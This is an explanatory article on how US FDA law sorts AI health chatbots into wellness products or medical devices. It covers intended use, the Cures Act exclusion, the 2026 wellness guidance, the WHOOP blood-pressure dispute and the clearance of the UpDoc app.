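# AI and the legal line between wellness and medical products

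## How the law decides whether a health product is medical

Companies sell a lot of software that promises to help people sleep, relax, exercise or feel better. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some of it as medical devices and leaves most of the rest alone as "wellness" products. Depending on the device, its maker may have to register with FDA, run a quality system, report injuries and get the agency's permission before selling it. FDA requires none of this for low-risk wellness products. Chatbots built on large language models (AI systems that learn to write from enormous amounts of text) are hard to sort into these two groups because one program can discuss bedtime routines and major depression in the same conversation.

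A user tells a chat assistant on her phone that she has slept badly for two weeks, worries about work and feels low. The assistant asks some questions, suggests a breathing exercise, helps her examine an anxious thought and checks in the next evening. The company could market the assistant with the line "helps you manage stress", "may help living well with anxiety" or "treats anxiety disorder". Its legal position would depend on which line the company chose, even though the code and conversations would be the same.

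### Three bodies of law

Section 201(h) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, reprinted by the law firm Akin Gump, defines a device as an instrument, machine, implant or similar article "intended for use in the diagnosis of disease or other conditions", or in curing, mitigating, treating or preventing disease, or "intended to affect the structure or any function of the body". A product that works mainly by chemical action in the body is not a device and is usually a drug. The wording about the body's functions is so broad that, read literally, it covers a treadmill and arguably an app that plays rain sounds to slow someone's breathing.

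State licensing laws govern the person doing the work. They reserve jobs such as medicine and psychotherapy for people who hold a license, and practicing without one is illegal even if the treatment is good. FDA mostly stays out of this area and generally does not second-guess a clinician who uses a legally marketed device in an unapproved way. A chatbot that conducts something close to a therapy session does not fit this division between products and practitioners, because it is a product doing a practitioner's job. Several states have responded with statutes on AI therapy. In August 2026, FDA floated a "competency" assessment for devices that use generative AI, loosely modeled on how physicians are trained and evaluated. Lawyers quoted soon afterwards in Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* worried about the agency's authority over devices that can perform a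 doctor's duties.

Consumer protection law governs how health products are advertised. The Federal Trade Commission enforces the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans deceptive advertising, and expects a company to have evidence for a health claim before making it. State attorneys general enforce similar statutes. These laws apply whether or not a product is a device. They matter most for wellness products, because FDA's decision to leave a product alone is not a finding that it works. *General Wellness* (2026), FDA's policy document for these products, states that being covered by the policy does not establish that a product is safe or effective.

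### Intended use

Whether a product is a medical device depends mostly on its intended use, meaning what the maker intends it for, and much less on what it can do. European and British rules have a parallel term, intended purpose. Drug law works the same way. In 1963, for example, a federal court in Michigan held that jars of ordinary honey were drugs because the seller had promoted honey as a panacea for various ailments.

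The same reasoning applies to the three descriptions of the chat assistant. "Helps you manage stress" is a general wellness claim. FDA gives claims to "promote relaxation or manage stress" as examples of this category, and does not treat software that plays music to "soothe and relax" as a device. The guidance's example for "may help living well with anxiety" is an imaginary Software Product V, which records the user's sleep, work and exercise and is said to help in this way as part of a healthy lifestyle. Because the claim names a condition, the product may legally be a device, but FDA does not intend to apply the device rules to it if the risk is low. This policy is called enforcement discretion, and the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products* (2026) places software with this kind of claim under it. The match is imperfect because Product V keeps a log,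 while the assistant holds a conversation. "Treats anxiety disorder" clearly falls outside the wellness policy, since FDA lists nearly the same words as an excluded claim.

A company decides for itself whether its product is a medical device and can start selling it without FDA approving that decision first, though FDA may disagree later. The law firm Bass, Berry & Sims (2026) describes companies that sell nearly identical software for sending patients' readings to their doctors but have reached opposite conclusions about whether it is a device. An update that predicts risk or suggests a diagnosis can also turn a non-device into a device, even if no one at the company planned it.

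### Evidence of intent

A company could lie about its intentions or keep quiet about them. 21 CFR 801.4 deals with this by defining intended use as the "objective intent" of the people legally responsible for the product's labeling (current text in the eCFR, *Meaning of intended uses*, 2021). A court infers that intent from outward facts, which can include labels, advertisements and other statements, the product's design or composition, and the circumstances in which the company distributes it. In the prosecution of a Minnesota shop that sold synthetic marijuana, the judge told jurors to ask what a reasonable person would conclude the seller intended, given all the relevant information.

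FDA defended this approach in the Federal Register (2021) when it last amended the rule. Some commenters wanted only promotional claims to count. FDA refused because a maker could then escape regulation by omitting those claims or printing false disclaimers. The agency cited several cases. One court treated "incense" labeled "not for drug use" as a drug because the overall circumstances showed that the vendor meant it as a cocaine substitute. Another rejected a glove maker's claim that its gloves were not for medical procedures, because its only customer bought them for that purpose. In a third case, a man sold the active ingredient of a cough suppressant for recreational use, and five customers died within four months. By this logic, a line such as "this is not therapy" in an app's terms of service helps the company but does not settle whether the app is a medical product.

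It is less clear how far these precedents apply to chatbots, since they concern drugs, gloves, sterilizers and similar goods. FDA also accepted that claims may be particularly significant when a product, such as honey, has no therapeutic or physiological effect of its own, while a product that does have such an effect is not automatically exempt because its seller makes no claims. It is not obvious whether a conversation that calms someone down has such an effect. The Supreme Court has not endorsed FDA's broad view. In a 2000 tobacco case, the majority declined to decide whether claims are the only evidence that counts, and the four justices who sided with the agency dissented.

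The 2021 amendment added "design or composition" to the regulation, although FDA maintained that it had always looked at both. Some commenters objected that this would discourage products with many possible uses. FDA replied with a software example: its reviewers may ignore a function that a firm has built in but locked, and the firm must obtain any necessary authorization before unlocking it. This approach works for a monitor with one disabled feature, but less well for a general-purpose assistant, a chatbot built for many tasks, such as ChatGPT or Claude. Such an assistant gains the ability to talk about panic attacks along with the ability to talk about everything else, and removing it takes deliberate effort.

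A product's intended use can also change when another company sells it. Under the regulation, a distributor or seller who intends a product for different uses than the original supplier did must supply labeling to match. Many health chatbots run on a foundation model, a large general AI model that another company often supplies. If a start-up sells such a model as a treatment for anxiety, the medical intent is the start-up's, whatever the supplier intended. FDA's thinking on generative AI is similar. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the agency expects the maker of the finished device to evaluate that device, and does not treat the foundation model as the thing under review.

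### What a maker merely knows

Companies often learn that people use their products in ways nobody advertised. Before 2021, the regulation's final sentence required a maker who knew of an unapproved use to provide adequate labeling for it. Read literally, this put device companies in an odd position, because doctors often lawfully use approved products for unapproved purposes. FDA proposed deleting the sentence in 2015, then issued a 2017 version that kept a labeling duty and tied it to the "totality of the evidence". Industry groups petitioned against that version, and FDA put it on hold. The final rule took effect on September 1, 2021. FDA Law Blog's *The 6-Year Saga Finally Ends* (2021), written from the industry's side, called it "a modest improvement".

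Under the amended text, a firm is not considered to intend an unapproved new use "based solely on that firm's knowledge" that health care providers prescribe or use its device that way. This protection covers only devices already legally on the market for at least one medical use, and only use by health care providers. Because of the word "solely," FDA can still count the firm's knowledge alongside other evidence.

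The 2021 amendment does not protect a wellness chatbot, because the chatbot has no authorized medical use and the people who use it for depression are customers, not clinicians. FDA's definitions for the rule separate products marketed for non-medical uses, such as dietary supplements and cosmetics, from authorized medical products, and a footnote denies the protection to anything not yet legally marketed for a medical use. So a company that finds in its chat logs that thousands of users are working through depressive episodes cannot cite the amendment in its defense. The logs do not necessarily make the chatbot a device, though. Under the general rule, use that the company knows about but does not advertise "may" show intent, and the regulation does not specify how much weight this evidence carries.

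### Why Congress exempted wellness software

The definition in section 201(h) is wide enough to raise the question of whether step counters are medical devices. FDA was already declining to regulate low-risk software when Senators Michael Bennet and Orrin Hatch proposed writing exemptions into law. In *Bennet, Hatch Reintroduce Bill to Cut Red Tape* (2015), published by Bennet's office, Bennet gave a calorie counter and an activity tracker as examples of low-risk products that did not need "in-depth oversight by the government". Hatch stressed clarity for software developers.

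The commercial argument for the bill was about uncertainty as much as cost. Bradley Merrill Thompson, a lawyer who supported the bill, argued that developers had shelved promising projects because they could not tell investors whether the products needed FDA clearance (Epstein Becker Green, *Bradley Merrill Thompson Quoted in "Senate Bill Imposes Limits on FDA Regulation"*). Health Data Management's *Senate bill imposes limits on FDA regulation of apps, software* reported that a Senate committee approved the bill by voice vote to avoid stifling innovation, and that AMIA, the medical informatics association, wanted more attention to the safety of health software.

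Congress enacted the exemptions in December 2016 as part of the 21st Century Cures Act. The wellness clause excludes from the device definition any software function intended "for maintaining or encouraging a healthy lifestyle", provided that it is unrelated to diagnosing, curing, mitigating, preventing or treating a disease or condition. Because the exclusion is statutory, FDA cannot treat such software as a device. Under its second description, which mentions anxiety, the chat assistant is protected only by FDA's enforcement discretion, which the agency can withdraw.

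Congress largely wrote FDA's existing practice on wellness apps into law in the 21st Century Cures Act. The National Law Review's *21st Century Cures Act and Its Effect on Digital Health* (2016) described much of the law as a codification of what FDA already did, and gave healthy-lifestyle software as an example. Citeline's *'Cures' Bill Circumvents FDA On Medical Software Regs* instead reported that industry lobbyists were "delighted" to see lawmakers get around the agency. The two accounts mostly concern different products, as the lobbyists were especially pleased about clinical decision support, software that helps someone choose a diagnosis or treatment.

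### Loophole or deliberate choice

Whether the exemption should cover a conversational assistant is now in dispute. One view is that it is a loophole, because lawmakers had in mind products like calorie counters, which don't respond when a user mentions feeling hopeless. A conversation can also change while the product's label stays the same. An assistant labeled "manage stress" could start with sleep tips and, twenty messages later, give something close to treatment advice. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that FDA, in its August 2026 discussion paper on generative AI, asked about systems that become more directive during an exchange and about patients who may be less able than clinicians to judge an answer.

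On the other reading, the exemption does what Congress meant it to do. Congress drew the line by purpose and made no exception for any technology. The wellness clause contains no risk test; the low-risk condition comes from FDA's policy. As a check, Congress required a public report every two years on the benefits and risks of the excluded software. The most recent one available, FDA's *Report on Risks and Benefits to Health of Non-Device Software Functions* (2024), found more benefits than risks. In January 2026, when chatbots were already in wide use, FDA reissued its wellness policy and somewhat expanded it. In October 2026, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) asked the agency not to stretch the word "device" to software functions outside the statutory definition.

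Some of this evidence has limits. The 2024 report's evidence stops at July 2024 and covers everything from billing systems to electronic records, so it can show little about chatbots that coach people through anxiety. The January 2026 changes were about wearable sensors. The Congressional Research Service points out that the new guidance does not specifically address AI products, but that omission could as easily be an oversight as a sign of approval. On the other side, senators' discussion of calorie counters does not narrow the words they enacted. The main disagreement is over whether the original reasons, low risk and certainty for developers, still apply to conversational software.

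FDA has not said which reading it accepts. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, reported that when FDA's advisory committee discussed AI for mental health in November 2025, the agency asked it to consider a hypothetical prescription therapy device for patients with diagnosed major depression. That product is plainly medical. FDA's 2026 discussion paper drew hundreds of comments, according to *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026), but Covington notes that it leaves open whether a given AI function is a device at all. FDA also says on the paper's web page, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, that the paper does not address whether its ideas would need new legal authority. If FDA came to see the exemption as a loophole, it could narrow its enforcement discretion, but only Congress could change the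 exclusion in the statute.

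## The FDA wellness policy, step by step

A health app can stay out of FDA review in three ways. Congress excluded healthy-lifestyle software from the definition of a device. FDA chooses not to enforce its rules against other low-risk wellness products, under the general wellness guidance it reissued on January 6, 2026. Under an older policy on device software functions, it also doesn't enforce them against a range of simple patient apps, including some for people with diagnosed psychiatric conditions. Much software relies on these routes. In a paper on digital mental health technologies, FDA wrote that most products on the market are consumer wellness apps it has neither reviewed nor authorized.

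### The exclusion in the statute

The 21st Century Cures Act added the wellness exclusion to the device law as section 520(o)(1)(B). It covers software functions that are intended to encourage a healthy lifestyle and are unrelated to disease. The rest of the section, printed in govinfo's *Title 21—Food and Drugs § 360j*, narrows the exclusion in one respect and strengthens it in another.

Congress excluded certain software functions, not whole products, from the definition of a device. If an app contains a sleep log and a tool that screens for depression, FDA cannot regulate the log as a device. It can regulate the screening tool, and in doing so it can consider how the log affects the tool's safety. *Is the Software Function Intended For Maintaining or Encouraging a Healthy Lifestyle*, FDA's online guide for developers, also treats each function separately. After finishing with one function,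 the developer returns to the first step for the next. Functions are easy to separate in an app with a button for each, but the chat assistant from the previous section provides sleep tips, breathing exercises and a discussion of an anxious thought through a single text box. Congress did not explain whether that is one function or three, and neither does FDA in its wellness guidance.

The exclusion is stronger because FDA has no ordinary way to take it back. Congress created a procedure for regulating excluded software that turns out to be dangerous, but it covers only software for patient records, the display of test results and clinical decision support. Under that procedure, FDA must find that use of the software is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences, publish its evidence and take public comments for at least 30 days before issuing a final order. Congress presumably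 left out wellness software because it did not expect products like calorie counters to injure people.

Another clause might help FDA regulate wellness chatbots that endanger their users. It preserves the agency's power over software that meets the criteria for class III, the highest-risk class of device, which needs FDA approval before sale. But class III is for products like pacemakers, and FDA would probably have to defend in court its position that an app sold for relaxation belongs there.

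### Two kinds of wellness claim

The general wellness guidance covers both physical products and software. Like other FDA guidance, it does not bind the agency, so companies treat it as a prediction of what the FDA will do. A product qualifies if it poses a low risk and its maker intends it only for general wellness.

FDA recognizes two kinds of general wellness claim. The more common kind does not mention any disease and concerns weight, fitness, relaxation and stress, mental acuity, self-esteem, sleep or sexual function. FDA's examples of permitted claims include improving concentration or decision-making, boosting self-esteem and increasing the flow of qi "energy". At this step, FDA considers the type of benefit claimed, not whether the benefit exists, so allowing the qi claim is not an endorsement of it.

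The other kind of claim names a disease. A company may connect a healthy lifestyle to a chronic disease or condition if experts generally accept that lifestyle plays an important role in it. Support can come from peer-reviewed publications or from statements by organizations such as the American Heart Association. The company must also say that the product either "may help to reduce the risk of" or "may help living well with" the condition. FDA says in the developer guide that any other wording falls outside the policy.

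Two of FDA's examples resemble the chat assistant. Software Product U coaches users in breathing techniques and relaxation skills, which may help people live well with migraine. Software Product V, from the previous section, is the log of sleep, work and exercise that "may help living well with anxiety".

Under the policy, the claim "helps people with anxiety" fails and "may help living well with anxiety" can pass, though many customers would take the two to mean the same thing. A small developer can apply most of this rule without hiring a lawyer, but a company can also satisfy it just by editing a sentence.

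The statute protects only software whose claims name no disease. *FDA Issues Revised Guidance on General Wellness Products* (2026), a note from the law firm Covington, explains that the statutory exclusion covers only software, so physical products must rely on the FDA's enforcement discretion whether or not their claims name a disease.

### What counts as low risk

The policy excludes a product on risk grounds if it is invasive (it pierces the skin or mucous membranes), if it is implanted, or if it involves an "intervention or technology" that could endanger users or other people unless specific regulatory controls apply. FDA gives lasers and radiation exposure as examples of such technology. It also advises companies to check whether the agency already regulates products of the same type.

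FDA's examples of products that fail are all physical. Those in the 2019 version of the guidance included tanning lamps, cosmetic implants, a skin-rejuvenating laser, an electrical stimulator for improving memory and an athletic product that drew blood from a vein to test for lactic acid. The 2026 examples include a wearable that estimates blood glucose for people interested in nutrition. FDA accepts the wearable's wellness claim, but the product fails because its microneedles pierce the skin.

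A chatbot can endanger a user without physical contact, for instance by encouraging them to stop taking a medication or by agreeing with a delusion. Whether the low-risk test covers such dangers depends on the phrase "intervention or technology".

The phrase could reasonably be read broadly. Psychologists routinely call talking therapy an intervention, and FDA offers lasers and radiation only as examples. The agency has also treated misleading information as a safety risk, arguing in its 2025 dispute with the wearables company WHOOP, discussed below, that a falsely low blood pressure reading could reassure someone who needed treatment. A chatbot could do similar harm by telling a severely depressed user there is nothing to worry about.

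The text mostly weighs against the broad reading. When FDA restates the test as question A3 at the end of the guidance, it drops the word "intervention" and asks only about technology. In the lactic acid example, the "intervention" was taking blood. An example about an exercise tracker supports the broad reading even less. FDA acknowledges that monitoring can be inaccurate but concludes that this needs no special controls "when made in the absence of disease or medical condition claims". By that reasoning, a company's claims help determine risk as well as intended use, and a chatbot sold for stress could count as low risk almost regardless of what it tells people. FDA could still adopt the broad reading, but the current text gives companies little reason to expect it.

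### Outputs and alerts

The main addition in 2026 concerns wearables with noninvasive sensors, such as optical ones, that estimate blood pressure, oxygen saturation, blood glucose or heart rate variability. The Congressional Research Service lists the conditions for treating them as wellness products. The maker must not intend the product to diagnose, prevent or treat disease, or to substitute for a device that FDA has authorized. The product must not include claims, functions or outputs that prompt or guide specific clinical action, or show values that mimic clinical ones unless the company has validated them. In a note to one of its examples, FDA adds that a wearable also loses its wellness status if claims about any of its functions imply medical or clinical use.

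The condition on clinical action limits the notifications a wearable can send. A notification telling the wearer to change a drug dose would clearly break it. Notifications about lifestyle are safer. For example, FDA allows a food log to alert the user, a relative or a health care provider to unhealthy eating. The agency is stricter about data from medical devices. It regulates software as a device if the software analyzes readings from a blood glucose monitor and warns the user when a reading falls outside a preset range.

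The sensor conditions are hard to reconcile with the older rules on claims. A company must not intend its wearable to prevent disease, but a wellness company may say that its product helps reduce the risk of type 2 diabetes, which is what most people mean by prevention. Covington warned more generally that companies may find the revision's ambiguities challenging in practice.

These conditions do not apply to a chat assistant without a sensor, though they might if the assistant interpreted readings from a smartwatch. They are still the closest the guidance comes to a rule about what a product tells its user. If FDA extended them to conversation, an assistant that scored users on a standard depression questionnaire would resemble a wearable that displays clinical values, and one that suggested switching antidepressants would be guiding clinical action.

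### The chat assistant in questions A1 to A3

FDA ends the guidance with three questions. Question A1 is whether the company makes only general health claims that name no disease. Question A2 is whether a claim that names a disease meets the conditions on accepted science and wording. Question A3 is whether the product is low risk.

Suppose the company advertises that the assistant "helps you manage stress". Stress management is on FDA's list, so the answer to A1 is yes and the company skips A2. The assistant pierces nothing and emits no radiation, so it passes A3 unless FDA takes the broad view of risk. If it passes, the company can conclude that it probably has a general wellness product.

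The developer guide reaches a similar answer without a risk test. Software for a healthy lifestyle that is unrelated to disease is "likely not a device", and the developer's analysis ends there. This follows the statute, which has no risk test either. The difference would matter if FDA decided that stress chatbots were not low risk. They would fall outside the guidance, but the statute would still exclude them, and FDA would have to argue that they were related to a disease in order to regulate them as devices.

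If the claim is "may help living well with anxiety", the answer to A1 is no, because anxiety is a condition. The wording passes A2. The requirement for accepted science is harder to judge. Product V shows that FDA accepts that routines of sleep, work and exercise can help people live with anxiety. But the assistant also helps its user examine an anxious thought, a technique from cognitive behavioral therapy, which is a standard psychological treatment. The company could say that questioning one's worries is a healthy habit, much like going to bed earlier. FDA could reply that a nightly, structured version of it for someone with anxiety is therapy. If the company wins that argument, the assistant must still pass A3, where FDA advises looking at similar regulated products. That advice counts against the assistant, because FDA has authorized prescription software that delivers behavioral therapy.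 If the assistant passes, it gets enforcement discretion.

"Treats anxiety disorder" fails both A1 and A2, so A3 never comes up.

### Apps for people with a diagnosis

A company whose product doesn't qualify under these questions can still look to FDA's *Policy for Device Software Functions and Mobile Medical Applications*. FDA issued the policy in 2013 and last revised it in September 2022, two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. FDA still lists that version as final.

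Under this policy, FDA does not intend to enforce device rules against software that helps patients manage their own disease without offering specific treatments or treatment suggestions. One example is software that helps people with diagnosed post-traumatic stress disorder, depression, anxiety or obsessive compulsive disorder maintain coping skills by giving them a "Skill of the Day" or audio messages to play when their anxiety rises. FDA's website also lists this example, along with apps that send motivational guidance to people recovering from addiction. Another example is software that takes a checklist of symptoms and returns a list of possible medical conditions with advice on when to see a professional.

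For mental health software, this policy is in some ways more permissive than the wellness guidance. The company can say that its users have a psychiatric diagnosis, and it does not have to use a set phrase. FDA allows this because it considers these functions a lower risk to the public. For coaching apps, FDA adds that a patient should be able to use the software safely without a professional's active oversight. If the condition is serious, the maker must not intend the app to replace professional treatment or discourage people from seeking it.

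The policy does not cover personalized medical advice. FDA actively regulates software that analyzes a particular patient's information and gives that patient a diagnosis or a treatment recommendation. A "Skill of the Day" app can offer every user the same breathing exercise, whereas the chat assistant picks an exercise based on what the user has just written. If it asks someone about their panic attacks and then recommends a technique, it looks a lot like software that makes a patient-specific treatment recommendation, even if the simpler app offers the same technique.

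FDA also tolerates software that uses a patient's age, sex and risk factors to provide patient-specific counseling, if the recommendations come from "well-known and established authorities". A company could argue that an assistant drawing on published clinical guidelines qualifies. The argument is weaker if a language model composes the advice, because the company cannot easily show that each answer comes from such an authority. For a company whose customers have diagnosed anxiety, a fixed library of exercises is therefore much safer legally than open-ended conversation.

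According to FDA, software that sends daily motivational tips "to reduce stress and promote a positive mental outlook" is not a device.

### The dispute over WHOOP's blood pressure feature

WHOOP sells a wrist-worn fitness band. In May 2025, it launched Blood Pressure Insights, which gave members a daily estimate of their blood pressure. FDA officials met the company twice that month, and on July 14 the agency sent it a warning letter (FDA, *WHOOP, Inc*, 2025). FDA considered the feature a medical device that WHOOP was selling without authorization, and it listed seizure, an injunction and civil penalties among the possible consequences.

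WHOOP had argued that it did not intend the feature for diagnosis and that the statutory wellness exclusion covered it. FDA rejected both points. It said that estimating blood pressure is "inherently associated" with diagnosing high or low blood pressure, so the feature had a medical purpose even if the company never claimed one. The agency noted that it had cleared other blood pressure monitors whose labels did not mention diagnosing hypertension. It also pointed to the feature's design, with its green, yellow and orange gauge, and to WHOOP's statement that higher blood pressure might indicate poor sleep. FDA thought WHOOP's disclaimers could not outweigh the design, and some people were already using the feature to monitor their hypertension.

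FDA also considered whether the feature could qualify as a wellness product that refers to a disease, and decided it was not low risk. Someone with hypertension might get a falsely low reading and feel reassured. If a doctor then measured high blood pressure, both patient and doctor might attribute it to nerves at the clinic. Treatment could then come late or not at all, possibly leading to a stroke or heart attack.

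Whoop disputed the letter, as the headline of Newsio's *Whoop says FDA is 'overstepping its authority'* (2025) shows. According to Fitt Insider's *WHOOP, FDA Clash Over Wellness Wearables* (2025), chief executive Will Ahmed called the letter "regulatory overreach" and pointed out that wellness products are already allowed to measure heart rate and breathing. He added that the feature tells users that it does not diagnose conditions and that they have to calibrate it with an ordinary cuff.

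The comparison with heart rate is a good one, since doctors use heart rate in diagnosis too. Taken far enough, FDA's "inherently associated" argument could cover weight and sleep, which the agency plainly accepts as wellness subjects. FDA's best reply is in a footnote to the letter, which quotes a definition of hypertension as higher than normal blood pressure. A high reading is therefore very nearly a diagnosis, which is not true of a bad night's sleep.

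Some FDA lawyers thought the agency had gone too far. In *Blood Pressure Rising*, Gonzalez, Petrikovsky and Newberger (2025) called its approach aggressive. They noted that less than a month earlier, the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., had told a House committee that he wanted all Americans to use wearables and had named WHOOP as an example.

One example in the January 2026 guidance closely resembles WHOOP's band. The wrist-worn product assesses activity and recovery and reports sleep, pulse rate and blood pressure, using an optical sensor for the last two. FDA treats it as a low-risk wellness product if the company has validated its blood pressure values and makes no claim that implies medical use. The agency closed the case on June 17, 2026. FDA's *WHOOP, Inc* (2026) cites the company's changes to the feature and its labeling, along with the new guidance, and says the agency does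 not intend to enforce the device rules against the feature "as modified".

SGB Media's *Whoop Gets a Win for BPI Feature* (2026) reported that WHOOP had trained its model on more than 32,000 sleep sessions from over 11,000 members and checked the results against clinical readings. The win was limited. WHOOP changed the product first, and FDA's letter covered only the changed version. FDA granted enforcement discretion without accepting WHOOP's claim that the statute excluded the feature, and it did not retract its argument about inherent association.

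That argument could matter for mental health software. If an app estimates the severity of a user's depression, FDA could say the estimate is inherently associated with diagnosing depression, even if the company calls it a "mood score". A conversation that just helps someone calm down is much less like the WHOOP case.

### How much the 2026 update changed

Commentators disagreed about how far FDA had deregulated. The law firm Cooley's *FDA Opens Aperture for Wearables in Latest General Wellness Guidance* (2026) described a shift in what the agency considers low risk. Boubker (2026), in *Digital Health Policy*, described FDA as relaxing restrictions on wearables and also on AI decision-making tools, because the agency had revised its decision-support guidance on the same day as the wellness guidance. Loeb & Loeb's *FDA Updates Its General Wellness Device Framework* (2026) took a middle position,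 that the formal definition of a wellness product was intact but companies had more leeway over which products could qualify.

Others thought the change was modest. Honigman's *FDA's Recent Updates to General Wellness and Clinical Decision Support Policies* (2026) acknowledged some added flexibility but argued that FDA had not rewritten its policies wholesale. ArentFox Schiff's *FDA Issues Updated Guidance on Low-Risk General Wellness Devices* (2026) likewise emphasized that the basic policy remained in place. Thomas Kingsley, a physician quoted in Pratt's *FDA signals softer stance on health devices* (2026), agreed that oversight had loosened but saw mostly a "formal alignment" with how FDA already handled these products.

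FDA's deregulation of blood pressure wearables was real. In July 2025, the agency told WHOOP in a warning letter that estimating blood pressure was not a low-risk function, and six months later it published an example of a very similar function that it did consider low-risk. Kingsley's description does not fit that case well, unless the letter departed from FDA's usual practice, as its critics suggested. FDA still requires the values to be validated, so it did not give up everything it had asked for.

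The update changed very little for chatbots. The 2019 version already allowed claims about stress and sleep, and it contained Software Product V, the two set phrases and the same three questions about risk. FDA did not change the device software policy. A company selling the chat assistant had essentially the same options in February 2026 as in December 2025.

FDA's broader direction is less clear. The Congressional Research Service notes that the agency plans to use enforcement discretion again in a pilot called TEMPO, which will let selected digital health devices into a federal health insurance program while FDA gathers real-world data on their benefits and risks. By contrast, RAPS's *Experts question need for more regulatory scrutiny of digital wellness devices* reports on two papers in the medical journal JAMA that raised the potential need for closer oversight of low-risk consumer health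 technology. In July 2026, FDA asked the public for evidence on how excluded software affects patient safety for its next report, which Congress requires every two years. According to Bass, Berry & Sims, the topics included how companies monitor for overreliance on their software.

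## What FDA requires once a chatbot counts as a medical device

A company that advertises a chat assistant as a treatment for anxiety disorder cannot use any of the wellness routes. Congress also exempted some clinical decision support software, but only software that advises health professionals. An assistant that treats patients directly generally needs FDA's permission before it goes on sale. FDA has given that permission to almost no products built on generative AI.

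### Software that advises professionals

The exclusion for decision support, in section 520(o)(1)(E) of the device law, applies only to software that meets four conditions. FDA explains how it interprets them in guidance last revised in January 2026.

The software must not analyze medical images, or signals and patterns from tests and sensors, which rules out programs that read X-rays, heart tracings or a series of glucose sensor readings. A chatbot that works only from typed text meets this requirement, but one that analyzes a patient's voice for signs of depression might not.

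It must also display or analyze medical information, either about a particular patient or general information such as clinical studies and practice guidelines. FDA takes this to mean information that professionals would normally discuss when making a decision about a patient.

The software's recommendations about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease must go to a health care professional. FDA distinguishes recommending from dictating, and its 2022 guidance expected software to offer more than one option. FDA relaxed this in 2026 and no longer intends to enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, provided that only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

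Finally, the professional must be able to review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that she does not rely mainly on the software. FDA wants makers to explain in plain language how their software works and what data supports it. This is harder with a language model, because the guideline it cites beside an answer may not be where the answer came from. A doctor can still check whether the guideline supports the answer, and Congress arguably required only that.

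If a psychiatrist asks a chatbot which antidepressants are safe to take with a blood thinner, and it answers with references, the software may well be exempt. If a patient asks the same question and gets the same answer, the exemption is unavailable, however good the references are, because the patient is not a health professional. Congress presumably assumed that a psychiatrist would notice a bad answer that a patient might miss.

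Software that doesn't qualify for this exemption is a device only if FDA also finds that it has a medical intended use. An assistant sold to patients as a treatment clearly has one.

### What the device route demands

FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk. Most makers of class I devices need only register and follow general rules. A class II device usually needs 510(k) clearance, for which the company shows that the device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, called the predicate. Class III devices need full approval, usually with clinical trials. If a product poses low or moderate risk but has no predicate, the company can file a De Novo request, which creates a new category that later products can cite.

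FDA already has a class II category for software that delivers behavioral therapy to people with psychiatric disorders. Makers must supply clinical data validating the therapy as the software delivers it, and must warn users that the software is not a stand-alone treatment. A chatbot sold to treat anxiety disorder would probably need a clinical trial to enter this category. FDA might decide that open-ended conversation differs too much from the scripted lessons of earlier products, in which case the company would need to submit a De Novo classification request.

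A company can get FDA clearance with much less evidence if its chatbot does something the agency already understands. UpDoc is a phone app that talks with adults who have type 2 diabetes and instructs them on insulin doses. According to FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary*, the company ran no clinical study. It submitted software documentation at the level FDA expects for high-concern software, and tests showing that patients and clinicians could use the app without dangerous mistakes. FDA compared UpDoc with a predicate, an older insulin-dosing product with the same intended use. FDA placed UpDoc in class II under a regulation written for lung-function calculators.

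The review took less than three months. FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* database records that the agency received the application on September 29, 2025 and cleared it on December 23.

UpDoc could take this route because its treatment is the insulin dosing, which is separate from the conversation. A clinician prescribes the app and sets the insulin type, the starting and maximum doses, and the rules for adjusting them, and the software computes each instruction from those settings. When an assistant helps a user examine an anxious thought, its words are the treatment, so FDA has no separate calculation to check.

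Clearance also limits later changes. A company can agree on a "predetermined change control plan" with FDA, listing the updates it may make without a new application. UpDoc's plan covers changes such as new insulin products, more languages and extra ways of entering data. All automated tests must pass after each change, and the dosing logic must stay deterministic, meaning the same inputs always give the same dose. The listed changes don't include replacing the underlying language model. FDA reminded the company in its clearance letter that a major change in intended use needs a new application.

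FDA's review fees are a modest part of the cost. In the fiscal year that ended in September 2026, the standard fee was $26,067 for a 510(k) and $173,782 for a De Novo, with discounts for small businesses. Clinical trials can cost far more, and a start-up has to pay for them before it has any sales. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) warns that evidence requirements "can bankrupt companies before they get to market". Innolitics is a consultancy that sells help with FDA applications and has lobbied for lighter requirements before sale, but its point about timing is sound. A company that sells the same assistant for "stress" can earn revenue from its first day.

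### How many generative AI devices FDA has authorized

After FDA published its August 2026 discussion paper, a spokesperson for its parent department told MedTech Dive that the agency had authorized more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, but none that used generative AI.

In June 2026, UpDoc described its app as the first cleared medical software with patient-facing large language models, according to McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens* (2026). However, FDA's decision summary never mentions a language model, only a "Conversation Service" and voice and text interactions.

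The explanation may be FDA's definition. For its 2024 advisory meeting, the agency defined a "GenAI-enabled device" as one in which generative AI is integral to the device. Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* infers from public documents that UpDoc's language model handles the conversation and passes structured facts to fixed rules, which compute the dose. If so, FDA could reasonably regard the language model as a way of entering data rather than as integral to the device. Whether or not UpDoc counts as a generative AI device, FDA has not authorized one for mental health.

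Companies are working in this area without authorization, some with FDA's agreement. TEMPO, the pilot described in the previous section, exempts participants from premarket authorization. One participant, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioral therapy over the phone through an AI voice agent. The agent is much closer to the chat assistant than UpDoc is, and patients can use it before FDA's usual review. FDA has also given breakthrough designation, which speeds up development and review, to a few generative tools for reading medical images.

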